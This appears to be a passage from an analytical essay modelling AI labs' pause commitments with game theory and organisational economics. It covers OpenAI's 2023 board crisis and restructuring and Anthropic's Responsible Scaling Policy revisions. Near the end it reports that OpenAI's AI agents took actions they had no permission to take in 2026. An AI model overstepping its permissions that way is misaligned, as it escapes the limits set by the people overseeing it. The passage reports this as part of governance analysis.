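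The size of a win-set depends on more than the ratification rule. People at home compare a proposed deal with having no deal, so those who would lose least without one are the hardest to win over. A's investors, for example, may be content to keep selling today's model in competition with B. A leader can gain such people's support with favours or through personal popularity. Putnam mentions car workers who did not understand their union leader's profit-sharing plan but would accept it because he wanted it. Favours work best on people whose support could change the result. If A needs all three factions, a bonus for the staff is wasted money, but anything that moves the investors from 4 weeks to 6 saves the deal.

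Division at home can sometimes make a deal easier. Putnam's main example is the Bonn summit of 1978, where West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to free its oil prices. Officials close to the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, already wanted a stimulus but could not overcome the finance ministry and the central bank. Schmidt acted reluctant and let the other governments push him into a policy he privately favoured. Cautious executives at a laboratory might use a rival's offer to pause in the same way, against investors they could not defeat alone. A chief executive who seems to dislike a pause may therefore welcome the pressure. A leader can also block a deal that people at home would accept. Putnam blames Woodrow Wilson for the American failure to ratify the Versailles Treaty, since most senators would have passed it with reservations that Britain and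 France could have accepted.

### Promises that a leader cannot keep

In the prisoner's dilemma, players break an agreement because they gain by cheating, which Putnam calls voluntary defection. Involuntary defection occurs when a leader means to keep a promise but fails to get it ratified. In the 1960s, for example, American trade negotiators agreed to abolish a method of valuing imports, but Congress refused to approve the change. Outsiders often cannot tell the two kinds of defection apart, and a leader who has chosen to break a promise has a strong incentive to blame people at home.

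A pause is more exposed to this problem than most treaties because a laboratory can resume at any time, so its factions must agree to keep pausing in every period. In the earlier example where investors and staff divided laboratory A's payoffs, the investors got more from a mutual pause than from a race, so they would vote for the pause. Once the rival had stopped, they would want to cheat unless their discount factor was at least 0.86. They could sincerely support the promise in January and refuse to keep it in February, even though the payoffs had not changed.

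According to prediction 3, a mutual pause lasts because each lab threatens to resume if the other does. A lab's factions must also agree to carry out that threat. Suppose B breaks the pause in its third week, and A's executives and investors want to resume but its staff don't, perhaps because the new model still frightens them. A resumes if two factions are enough. If all three must agree, the staff can keep A paused, and B can predict this before it cheats.

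In the two-laboratory game, let p be the probability, as B sees it, that A manages to resume in the period after B cheats. Assume that if A fails to resume then, it never does. B gets 5 in the first period, and in each later period it gets 1 if A has resumed and 5 if A has not. Cheating is therefore worth

5 + δ(p + 5(1−p))/(1−δ).

Keeping the pause is still worth 3/(1−δ). Multiplying both by 1−δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4pδ, and so B keeps the pause when

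pδ ≥ 0.5.

If A is certain to resume, the patience threshold stays at 0.5. If the probability p that A resumes is 0.8, the threshold rises to 0.625, and a pause that held at a discount factor of 0.6 now fails. If p is 0.5 or less, no amount of patience can sustain the pause. The faction that most wants to stop can therefore undermine a mutual pause if the rival expects that faction to keep A from resuming.

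The laboratories could avoid this problem by agreeing to a pause that lapses every two weeks unless both renew it. A would then resume by default, so its staff would have no decision to block. But A's investors would have a chance to end the pause at every renewal.

### Five days in November

Events at OpenAI in November 2023 showed that a laboratory can need the assent of people whose agreement its legal documents do not require. On Friday 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. In its announcement, OpenAI (2023) described the nonprofit OpenAI, Inc. as the overall governing body for all its activities. Most of the nonprofit's directors were independent, and none of the independent directors held shares in the business. Four directors made the decision, and legally they needed nobody else's agreement. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and the independent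 members Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The four wrote that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and that they had lost confidence in him.

The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They removed Greg Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as an employee. He quit the same day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed news of three more departures, including that of Jakub Pachocki, the director of research. While still interim chief, Murati pressed for Altman's return, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. After two days the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of Twitch. Shear threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing.

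Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI but had no vote on its board. On Monday 20 November, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group there. The same day, OpenAI's staff sent the board an open letter threatening to follow the two men unless the directors reinstated them and then resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. Murati signed, as did Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier and now publicly regretted it.

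The staff also had money at stake. They had been about to sell some of their shares to a group of investors led by Thrive Capital, at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The buyers were unlikely to pay that for a company whose researchers were leaving.

In Putnam's terms, Microsoft's offer gave the staff less to lose by refusing the board's decision, and the share sale gave them more to lose by accepting it. Both were reasons to sign, so it is impossible to tell from the signatures how many people signed for the money, how many out of loyalty to Altman, and how many because they thought the board had behaved badly. Colleagues were also watching who signed. Microsoft had two roles in the dispute, as an investor with billions to lose and as an employer ready to hire everyone. Putnam noticed the same thing in negotiations over mining rights, where one multinational company might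 privately advise the governments on both sides.

Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a software executive, became chairman. The old board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but it could not run OpenAI without staff who refused to work for it. As with the trade unions in Putnam's example, the staff's refusal decided the outcome without a formal vote.

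### What the directors were worried about

The evidence points to a dispute about trust, although many people assumed at the time that the directors had tried to stop a dangerous technology. After Altman's return, the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its review, reported in March 2024, found that the dismissal had not arisen from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) says the precise dynamics remain contested, but it also cites the review's finding of a breakdown in trust. The directors had misjudged what their own staff would accept, and WilmerHale found that they had not expected their decision to destabilize the company.

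Much more came out after Elon Musk, an early backer of OpenAI, sued it, alleging that it had betrayed its nonprofit mission. In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever testified that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct at the independent directors' request, and that most of its screenshots came from Murati. At the trial in spring 2026, he said he had been weighing his concerns for about a year (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). Toner testified that the directors had acted on "a pattern of behavior" with no single cause (Newsday). In her testimony, Murati complained of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). Altman told the court that there had been misunderstandings and he had not tried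 to deceive the board (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026).

All these witnesses had something to defend, and Musk's lawyers wanted to damage Altman's credibility, but the former directors and Murati described the same problem. None of this testimony is about a plan to pause. Sutskever and Murati need not have been confused when they changed sides. Each may have preferred OpenAI without Altman to OpenAI with him, and either to no OpenAI, but by Monday the first option was no longer available.

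The quarrel does bear on pauses, because directors cannot delay a launch they don't know about, whatever their legal powers. Toner testified that she found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter and was used to the board not being very informed, as Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported from the courtroom.

### Who has to agree now

The dismissal and its reversal set off OpenAI's effort to change its structure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The company first proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states, pushed it to keep the nonprofit in charge, and the parties settled the terms in October 2025. The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation, and it oversees OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which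 must pursue a stated mission as well as profit.

The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them, through a special class of share. It could sell its whole financial stake and still choose the board, as Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. When the restructuring closed, the foundation held 26 percent of the company, Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. None of these other shareholders can vote a director out. At Anthropic, by contrast, the founders kept a narrow majority of the votes on general shareholder matters when the company went public.

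The foundation's Safety and Security Committee is the most important body for a pause. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), it can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Formally, then, investors have no say over a delay on safety grounds. In the earlier example, this removes the investors' column and leaves a win-set of up to 8 weeks.

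The committee's chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk trial that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model and that its requests for more data had caused other delays. He said that nobody had pushed back, and he described no conflict like the one in 2023. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, welcomed this testimony but noted how little is public about when and why the committee stepped in. The lack of resistance could mean that the committee is strong, or that it asked only for delays that everyone would have accepted anyway.

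The committee's power may be limited in other ways. The published terms expressly allow it to stop a release and give it a right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has not explained how far that right extends, so it is unclear whether the committee could stop a training run. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. According to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), all but two of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. As a member of the committee, he is likely to ask for more than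 trivial delays.

The restructuring changed the informal side of ratification much less. Staff can still resign together. Investors cannot outvote the foundation, but they can refuse to buy more shares, and OpenAI issued ordinary shares partly because it needed billions more from them (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI also removed the limit on investors' returns, so shareholders, including many employees, now have more to gain if the company grows very large. This makes it less safe to assume that staff will favour the longest pause, although some pressed for a slowdown in 2026. A long pause could also shrink the foundation's budget for charity, because the foundation's stake grows with the company's success, which Taylor (2025) presents as an advantage in *Built to benefit everyone*.

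### The promise to stop and assist

OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains a much older commitment that would demand more than a delay. The Charter defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions, so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

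A laboratory that cared only about winning would never keep this promise, because in the two-laboratory game that would mean accepting a payoff of 0 for good while helping the rival get 5. The promise makes sense for a laboratory that cares how AGI turns out but not who builds it. In the race model of Armstrong and his co-authors, that is a team with zero enmity, which values a rival's success as highly as its own. OpenAI expressed almost exactly this preference in its Charter, where it said it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve safe and beneficial AGI. A unitary laboratory with those preferences would be rational to step aside.

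A commitment to stop competing and assist a rival would be hard to ratify. Investors would have to accept that their company had stopped competing. The staff would have to work for the benefit of people they had spent years trying to beat, and would probably see their shares lose value. The safety committee can halt a release, but it cannot make anyone assist a rival. In November 2023 the staff showed that nearly all of them could move to another company, so this kind of help is physically possible. But they were threatening to follow their chief executive to a partner that had promised them jobs.

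OpenAI may have come closer to such an arrangement that same week. Sutskever testified in 2025 that, just after the dismissal, the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. He said he was very unhappy about the idea and that practical obstacles ended the talks. The directors were negotiating in a crisis and were not invoking the Charter. Even so, a board that could not replace its chief executive would have had little hope of getting the same staff and investors to accept a merger with a competitor.

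Executives could also avoid the promise without openly breaking it. The Charter does not name anyone to judge whether a rival is safety-conscious or close to success. It also applies only if the rival would succeed "before we do", and in a tight race executives at any laboratory can convince themselves that they are ahead. According to Christiano, OpenAI has predicted that AI might be able to automate AI research fully within 18 months. A company that expects this of its own models is unlikely to decide that it should help a rival instead.

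It is unclear whether the clause still stands. Nine months before the crisis, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited it as one of the ways the company kept its incentives aligned with a good outcome. Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI must publish the Charter and, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), use the Charter's principles in carrying out its mission. Yet Altman's *Our principles* (2026) sets out five principles for OpenAI's work without repeating the promise. Euronews (2026) took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Altman did write that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That is closer to a mutual pause and would require much less of staff and investors. Not For Private Gain has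 asked OpenAI whether it still stands by the original clause and what it has done to prepare for it.

### Whose word binds OpenAI

Prediction 7 is that a chief executive's pledge commits the laboratory as long as payoffs are unchanged. The events of November 2023 test this only indirectly, because nobody had promised to pause. They are strong evidence against the assumption that whoever holds legal authority can commit the laboratory, but weaker evidence about chief executives, because the chief executive prevailed. If anything, the staff's loyalty suggests that Altman could win their support for a decision that required sacrifice when the old board could not, much as the union leader did with his car workers. But supporting Altman in 2023 also protected the staff's jobs and their share sale. A long pause would require them to give something up, so their signatures don't show how they would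 respond to one.

Most of the changes in payoffs between Friday and Tuesday, such as Microsoft's offer and the staff's threat to leave, were reactions to the board's decision that the directors had failed to foresee. The unitary model assumes that a laboratory cannot be surprised by its own employees, though it may be wrong about its rivals. Its defenders could still point out that any sensible decision-maker would have reconsidered once the payoffs changed. But a rival considering a mutual pause with OpenAI would have to allow for such surprises, and would need a higher discount factor for the pause to be worth keeping.

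## Anthropic, 2023 to 2026: a safety mission and a pledge to pause

OpenAI's directors lost the struggle of November 2023 because the staff did not share their goals. A laboratory might find its promises easier to keep if everyone in it had joined for the same purpose, and Anthropic comes closest to that description. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021 to make advanced AI safe. In September 2023 it promised to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models, but in February 2026 it withdrew the promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did. Economic models of organizations with a mission help explain why a laboratory might make such a promise and later drop it without caring any less about safety.

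### Staff who care about the result

Economists say an organization has a mission if some of its people value its success for reasons other than money. *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) models an employer and a worker who attempt a project that either succeeds or fails. The chance of success equals the worker's effort, e, which costs the worker e²/2. The employer cannot observe effort, and the worker has no savings to put up as a guarantee, so the employer offers a low fixed wage and a bonus b for success. Success is worth π (pi) to the employer and b + θ (theta) to the worker, where θ measures how much the worker cares about this employer's mission.

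A worker who gains b + θ from success chooses e = b + θ, since any further effort would cost more than it brought in. The employer keeps π − b when the project succeeds, and so picks the bonus that makes (π − b)(b + θ) as large as possible. If the worker has no attractive offer elsewhere, that bonus is

b = (π − θ)/2, or nothing if θ is larger than π.

If π is 0.6, a worker who cares only about money gets a bonus of 0.3 and makes an effort of 0.3, which leaves the employer with 0.09 on average before paying the fixed wage. If the worker also believes in the mission, with θ at 0.2, the bonus falls to 0.2, effort rises to 0.4, and the employer's average gain rises to 0.16. The gain rises because belief in the mission partly replaces the bonus as a reason to make an effort, and the employer pays nothing for that belief.

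People believe in different missions. Besley and Ghatak show that when people can change jobs freely, the only stable arrangement matches each worker with an employer who shares their mission. A matched pair has more value to divide, so people in mismatched pairs could always find partners and terms they preferred.

When profit-seeking employers bid hard for workers, an employer with a mission has to match their offers, less a discount for θ, to keep its staff. High salaries at an AI laboratory therefore don't prove that its staff are indifferent to its mission, because rival offers are so large that even a heavily discounted salary would be high. Besley and Ghatak find some support for their account in American hospitals, where for-profit owners tied managers' pay to performance more than nonprofit owners did, and where nonprofits increased their use of performance pay as competition grew.

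Shared belief also makes an organization slow to change. Suppose a new strategy would raise π from 0.6 to 0.7 but lower θ from 0.2 to 0.05 because the worker likes it less. The employer's gain would drop from 0.16 to 0.14, so even an employer who values success only for the money will reject the strategy. Besley and Ghatak offer this as a reason public bureaucracies resist reforms that make financial sense.

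By the same arithmetic, the investors in a laboratory have a selfish reason to respect a pledge that its staff value. But if leaders persuade the staff that dropping the pledge serves the mission, θ does not fall. If they fail, the laboratory can replace disappointed staff with people who prefer the new policy, so the fall in θ may not last. Besley and Ghatak also worry about mission drift, in which an employer hires people for one purpose and then pursues another, and they see it as an argument for a board of trustees. Anthropic has such a body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

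### A promise that is less profitable to break

Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-Profit Entrepreneurs*, argue that even a founder with no mission can make a believable promise by giving up the right to take profits home. An example with invented numbers shows how this works. A nursing home owner takes payment in advance, and no contract can specify what good care is. Customers would pay 100 for good care and 70 for poor care. Good care costs 60 to provide and poor care 50, and the owner puts the damage to his reputation from poor care at 6.

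Once the customers have paid, the owner of an ordinary firm gains 10 and loses 6 by cutting corners, so he cuts them. The customers expect this and pay only 70, which leaves him with 14 after costs of 50 and the damage of 6.

If he registers the home as a nonprofit, he can spend the surplus only on things like a nicer office, which he values at half their cost. Cutting corners now brings him 5 and still costs him 6, so he provides good care, and customers who know this will pay 100. The surplus of 40 is worth 20 to him, more than the 14 he would have made as an ordinary owner, so he chooses nonprofit status purely out of self-interest.

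In their abstract, Glaeser and Shleifer extend the argument to donors, volunteers and employees. Someone who accepts lower pay for the sake of a mission is like a customer who pays in advance, because both give something up before they know whether the founder will keep his word. The drawback of the arrangement is that a manager who gains little from profit also has little reason to avoid waste, according to an account of the paper by SIOE, a society of economists who study institutions and organizations.

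In the two-laboratory game, a laboratory that cheats on a mutual pause gets 5 instead of 3. If its owners could enjoy only half of the extra 2, the temptation payoff would be 4 and the patience threshold would fall from 0.5 to (4−3)/(4−1), or about 0.33. OpenAI's cap on investors' returns reduced the temptation to cheat in this way until the company removed it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, like OpenAI Group, but its investors and many of its staff own shares that gain value as the company grows. Its promise to pause therefore had little of the protection that Glaeser and Shleifer describe, and depended on its people's beliefs and on how bad they would look if they broke it.

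### What a mission does to the pause game

Suppose laboratory A thinks its own work is dangerous and counts each period it continues as a loss of 1.5. Laboratory B keeps the original payoffs. The table gives A's payoffs before this change, after it, and after a further change in which A also loses 1 whenever it pauses while B continues.

| | Original game | With the mission cost | With the frontier cost as well |
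|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A continues, B pauses | 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| A pauses, B continues | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Both continue | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With the mission cost alone, A would rather pause by itself and get 0 than race and get −0.5, so it would keep a lone pause, contrary to prediction 1. But B knows that if the two agree to pause and B breaks the agreement, A will stay paused, and B can collect 5 in every period. A's threat to resume racing permanently is no longer credible, so B won't keep the agreement, however patient it is.

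A milder threat would be for A to resume for one period while B pauses as a penance, after which both would pause again. A would be willing to do this because it receives 3.5 when it continues while B pauses. But B receives 0 during that period, and the arrangement holds only if B's discount factor is at least 0.67.

A laboratory with a safety mission may also want to stay at the frontier, among the laboratories with the most capable models. There it can do safety research on those models, show others which precautions are practical and get governments to listen. The last column subtracts 1 from A's payoff for losing that position. Pausing alone now gives A −1, which is worse than the −0.5 from racing, so A will no longer pause alone and its threat to resume is credible again. A's patience threshold is (3.5−3)/(3.5+0.5), or 0.125, because it gains so little by cheating. B's threshold is still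 0.5, so a mutual pause requires B to be reasonably patient. If B had the same mission as A, a patience of 0.125 would be enough for both.

A is equally concerned about danger in both versions, yet it keeps a lone pause in one and abandons it in the other. Its choice changes at a frontier cost of 0.5. An observer who saw A drop a promise to pause alone could not tell from that act whether A now worried less about danger or cared more about its place at the frontier.

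### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely following the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. Models of the time, such as Claude 2, belonged to ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and act on its own. Each level required the company to have certain security measures in place before training a model and certain protections before releasing it.

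Anthropic (2023) wrote that the scheme committed it to pause scaling or delay releases whenever its ability to build models outpaced its ability to meet the safety requirements. It would test for dangerous abilities every three months and each time a model's effective computing power grew fourfold. The tests would give warning well before a model reached the danger point. If a test gave a warning before the safety measures for the next level were ready, training would stop. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Customers would keep the models they already had during that time.

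The policy left little room to cite competitors as a reason to continue. In a footnote, Anthropic said it would measure the danger of its models against a world without other companies' language models, so a catastrophic risk from a rival's model would not make the same risk from its own acceptable. The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards imminent catastrophe, and even then the company would loosen its rules only after consulting governments. A laboratory that followed this text would stay paused while others continued, as laboratory A does with the mission cost alone.

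Anthropic also said that the policy would change over time. The board could amend it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose agreement it did not need. But the company expected most changes to be incremental, such as adding a new safety level, and it called the requirements for ASL-3 "difficult, binding constraints". *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's response to a British government initiative, said that the company was adopting the policy unilaterally and that the commitment to pause was perhaps the policy's most notable feature.

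### Eight revisions

The pledge survived the first three revisions. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) restated the commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. But it allowed up to six months between full assessments instead of three, and it no longer required the company to show a fixed safety margin between its models and the danger point, which Anthropic said the science could not yet support. The company also admitted some lapses under the first version, including a set of tests that it finished three days late.

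Version 2.1, of March 2025, added thresholds for weapons development and for AI that automates AI research. It also ended Anthropic's promise to define the tests for each safety level before reaching the level below. Version 2.2, of May 2025, narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic put ASL-3 protections into effect for the first time that same month.

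Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic now separated what it would do regardless of what others did from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved the strictest requirements into the second category. It put its own plans into a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals on which it would grade itself. It also promised to publish Risk Reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

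Anthropic followed with four smaller revisions by July. In version 3.1, after readers had asked for clarification, Anthropic (2026) stated that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. None of the four restored the pledge. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2026) says that it "would strongly consider" pausing in cases the policy does not cover, but that it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally.

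The trust has gained some power since 2023. Under version 3.4, both the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report if Anthropic judges the danger from the industry's models to be high but wants to go ahead largely because rivals would create much of that danger anyway. However, the board still only has to consult the trust before rewriting the policy, as in 2023, so it could remove the requirement for joint approval without the trust's consent.

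### Why the company changed its mind

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for version 3.0. First, its tests were much less conclusive than it had hoped. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Larger studies took so long that stronger models were out before the results came in. Second, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, the requirements for higher levels might be impossible for one company to meet. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, according to which security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

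Anthropic could have written easy requirements for the higher levels and claimed to meet them, but it said that this would defeat the purpose of the policy. In the policy, it described a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. It added that this situation had not yet arisen.

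Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had worked with METR, the evaluation group, to devise the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he wrote that he had pushed for the change for about a year and did not regret it. He said such policies were meant to make companies work urgently on safety measures, test practices that laws could later require, and build agreement about the risks, and that a voluntary pause had never been a central goal. METR's introduction to the idea had suggested an escape clause for developers whose rivals did not pause.

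Karnofsky's most telling argument is that a pledge to stop when danger appears discourages a company from assessing the danger honestly. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well reach the next thresholds within two years. The policy seemed to require protection against state-backed attackers at that point, which Karnofsky thought the company could not achieve without a pause of perhaps several years. The people who judged whether a model had crossed a threshold therefore knew that a "yes" could do the company great damage. Karnofsky did not think they had made any unreasonable calls, but he had felt enormous pressure to find that the models had not crossed the thresholds. This incentive was a real defect in the old policy, although outside assessors with the final say could have reduced it without removing the pledge.

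Karnofsky also doubted that a lone pause would persuade anyone. He expected that for a long time the company would be unable to prove its models safe or convince others that they were dangerous. If it paused during that time, he thought, governments would see a false alarm, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire. A company near the front of a race is also in a better position to propose that everyone stop, because nobody can dismiss the proposal as an excuse for falling behind. He allowed that a lone pause might one day be right, but he didn't think anyone could describe the circumstances well enough in advance to promise one.

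He also denied that the present race is a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a lone pause as an opportunity. But the same is true in a prisoner's dilemma, where B gets 5 by continuing while A pauses. The objection is stronger if it is about mutual pauses, because a laboratory that expects to overtake the leaders may prefer a race to a pause that leaves it in fourth place. If B gets 0.5 from a mutual pause and 1 from a mutual race, A's threat to resume will not persuade B to pause, and A has nothing to gain from offering B a deal.

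### Had anyone promised?

Critics answered that Anthropic had broken its word. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the abandoned commitments included one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. GovAI, an AI policy research centre, similarly wrote in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy had committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level.

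The evidence most awkward for Anthropic came from conversations. One critic wrote that employees had said on more than a dozen occasions that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Ulysses had himself tied to resist the Sirens, and had invited the critic to hold Anthropic to it. Others said that people had made career decisions because of the promise. If so, those people were in the position of the employees in Glaeser and Shleifer's argument, who give something up before they know whether the founder will keep his side of the bargain.

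Karnofsky agreed that people could easily have thought Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause even if other labs did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. But he had always regarded the first policy as a draft that might change beyond recognition, and he pointed out that Anthropic had kept the right to revise it. In the discussion that followed, he said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. His critics replied that a promise is not a commitment if a company's leaders can cancel it whenever they think it unwise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, claimed to have expected this. Mowshowitz's essay quotes him as saying that he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever had any faith in the policy.

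The critics have the better case on the 2023 wording. Anthropic said it expected incremental changes and ruled out its rivals' conduct as an excuse, which did not lead readers to expect that it would remove the pledge because of that conduct. Karnofsky is right that the text allowed amendments, and no careful reader could have thought the pledge irrevocable. But the employees who called it binding probably believed what they said. They had a motive to believe it, because working for a company that had bound itself was part of what made the job worth having. In Besley and Ghatak's terms, the belief raised θ whether or not it was true.

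### Recruits as a source of pressure

Amodei claimed in November 2026 that recruits' choices push rival laboratories to copy good practices. Besley and Ghatak's model can explain why. A researcher who cares about safety and works at a laboratory with a safety mission will leave for a rival only if the rival pays extra to make up for the lost mission benefit, θ. If the rival adopts the practices the researcher values, it can hire the same person for less, and adopting them may cost less than the extra pay.

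Other laboratories have copied some of Anthropic's safety measures. As Anthropic noted, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first Responsible Scaling Policy, and some companies later added filters like Anthropic's to block questions about biological weapons. Competition for recruits may have contributed, as may the British government, which was urging companies to adopt such policies in the autumn of 2023. Separating the two influences would require knowing how many people turned down job offers and why, and Amodei has an obvious interest in the answer. A filter is cheap next to the salaries of leading researchers, but a long pause could make a laboratory lose its position, so recruits would have to care a great deal about pauses to make copying one worthwhile.

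Sorting can even make a mutual pause harder to sustain. Suppose the total concern about danger is fixed, enough to give one laboratory a mission cost of 1.5 or two laboratories a mission cost of 0.75 each. If all the worried researchers work at A, and A cares enough about the frontier to make its threat credible, A's patience threshold is 0.125 and B's is 0.5. If they divide equally between the two, each laboratory gets 4.25 from cheating and 0.25 from a race, so each threshold is (4.25−3)/(4.25−0.25), or about 0.31. At a discount factor of 0.4, the pause holds when the worried researchers are divided equally but fails when they all work at A, because B then has none and its threshold is above 0.4.

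This leaves out any influence A's example has on B, which is what Amodei was talking about. Sorting helps only if that influence outweighs B's loss of cautious staff. Nothing in the record so far shows that it does for pauses.

### Payoffs, or a new reading of the mission?

Anthropic's conduct fits prediction 1, that no laboratory pauses alone if doing so would make it lose ground, despite the company's 2023 pledge. Anthropic never had to keep that pledge at a great disadvantage to itself. The policy forced one big upgrade, the move to ASL-3, and the company found that it could meet the requirements alone and at reasonable cost. Once its leaders foresaw a much more burdensome obligation, they removed it, and Anthropic's six-week training delay in late 2026 came after the pledge was gone. The prediction does not explain why a laboratory would promise to pause alone. In 2023 the promise could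 attract staff and influence rivals, and the burden of keeping it was still some years away.

Prediction 3 is that the threat to resume sustains a mutual pause. Anthropic almost gave up that threat under its original policy, because it would have stayed paused whatever its competitors did, short of an emergency. A rival that wanted to keep racing had no reason to join the pause. Version 3.0 restored Anthropic's freedom to resume and added promises to delay if it is clearly ahead or if all its close competitors can show stronger protections than its own. This removed an obstacle to a mutual pause, but a credible threat helps only against a rival that would rather pause together than race, and Karnofsky believes some of Anthropic's rivals would not. These events are consistent with the prediction but did not really test it.

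Prediction 7 holds up less well. It allows a laboratory to break its pledge if there is a change in its payoffs, its patience or what it can observe about its rivals. Some of these did change between 2023 and 2026, as the higher thresholds came closer and Washington lost interest in safety rules. Yet Karnofsky wrote that the poor prospects for regulation were already well known by February 2026, and that he did not think the risk from current models was high. Anthropic said that the harmful race it was preparing for had not begun. The argument about rivals was not new either, because METR had published its escape clause in 2023, and Anthropic had chosen much stricter wording for its own policy.

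In 2023 Anthropic asked whether its own models were dangerous, and refused to let other companies' models affect the answer. By 2026 it was asking whether the world would be safer if Anthropic stopped. This was the biggest change, and in the altered game it amounts to raising the frontier cost from below 0.5 to above it while leaving the commercial payoffs unchanged.

A defender of the unitary model could argue that the company learned from three years of ambiguous tests. On this view, it came to believe that a pause would convince fewer people than it had expected, so the expected payoff of pausing fell even if its values had not changed. The trouble with the biological tests gives this explanation some support. But if every reinterpretation of a mission counts as a change in payoffs, prediction 7 can never fail, and it cannot help a rival predict how long a pledge will last.

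The model also leaves out who reinterpreted the commitments. According to Mowshowitz, Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made them. He arrived already convinced that companies should not slow down alone, argued for that view inside the company for about a year, and led the work on the new policy. Others there may well have agreed with him from the start. Even so, the arguing would have been unnecessary if the company were a single actor with fixed preferences.

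## OpenAI, August to October 2026: training pauses that followed incidents

Anthropic gave up its promise to pause before keeping it had hurt the company much. Under its own safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI was also supposed to slow down if a model became dangerous enough. It slowed down several times in the summer and autumn of 2026, mostly after its AI agents had done things they had no permission to do. A laboratory that calculates the best speed for its research ought to be able to slow down before an accident as well as after one, so the timing needs explaining. Richard Cyert and James March offered a general explanation in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), arguing that firms mostly leave things alone until some result falls below what people there consider good enough.

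### Goals, shortfalls and routines

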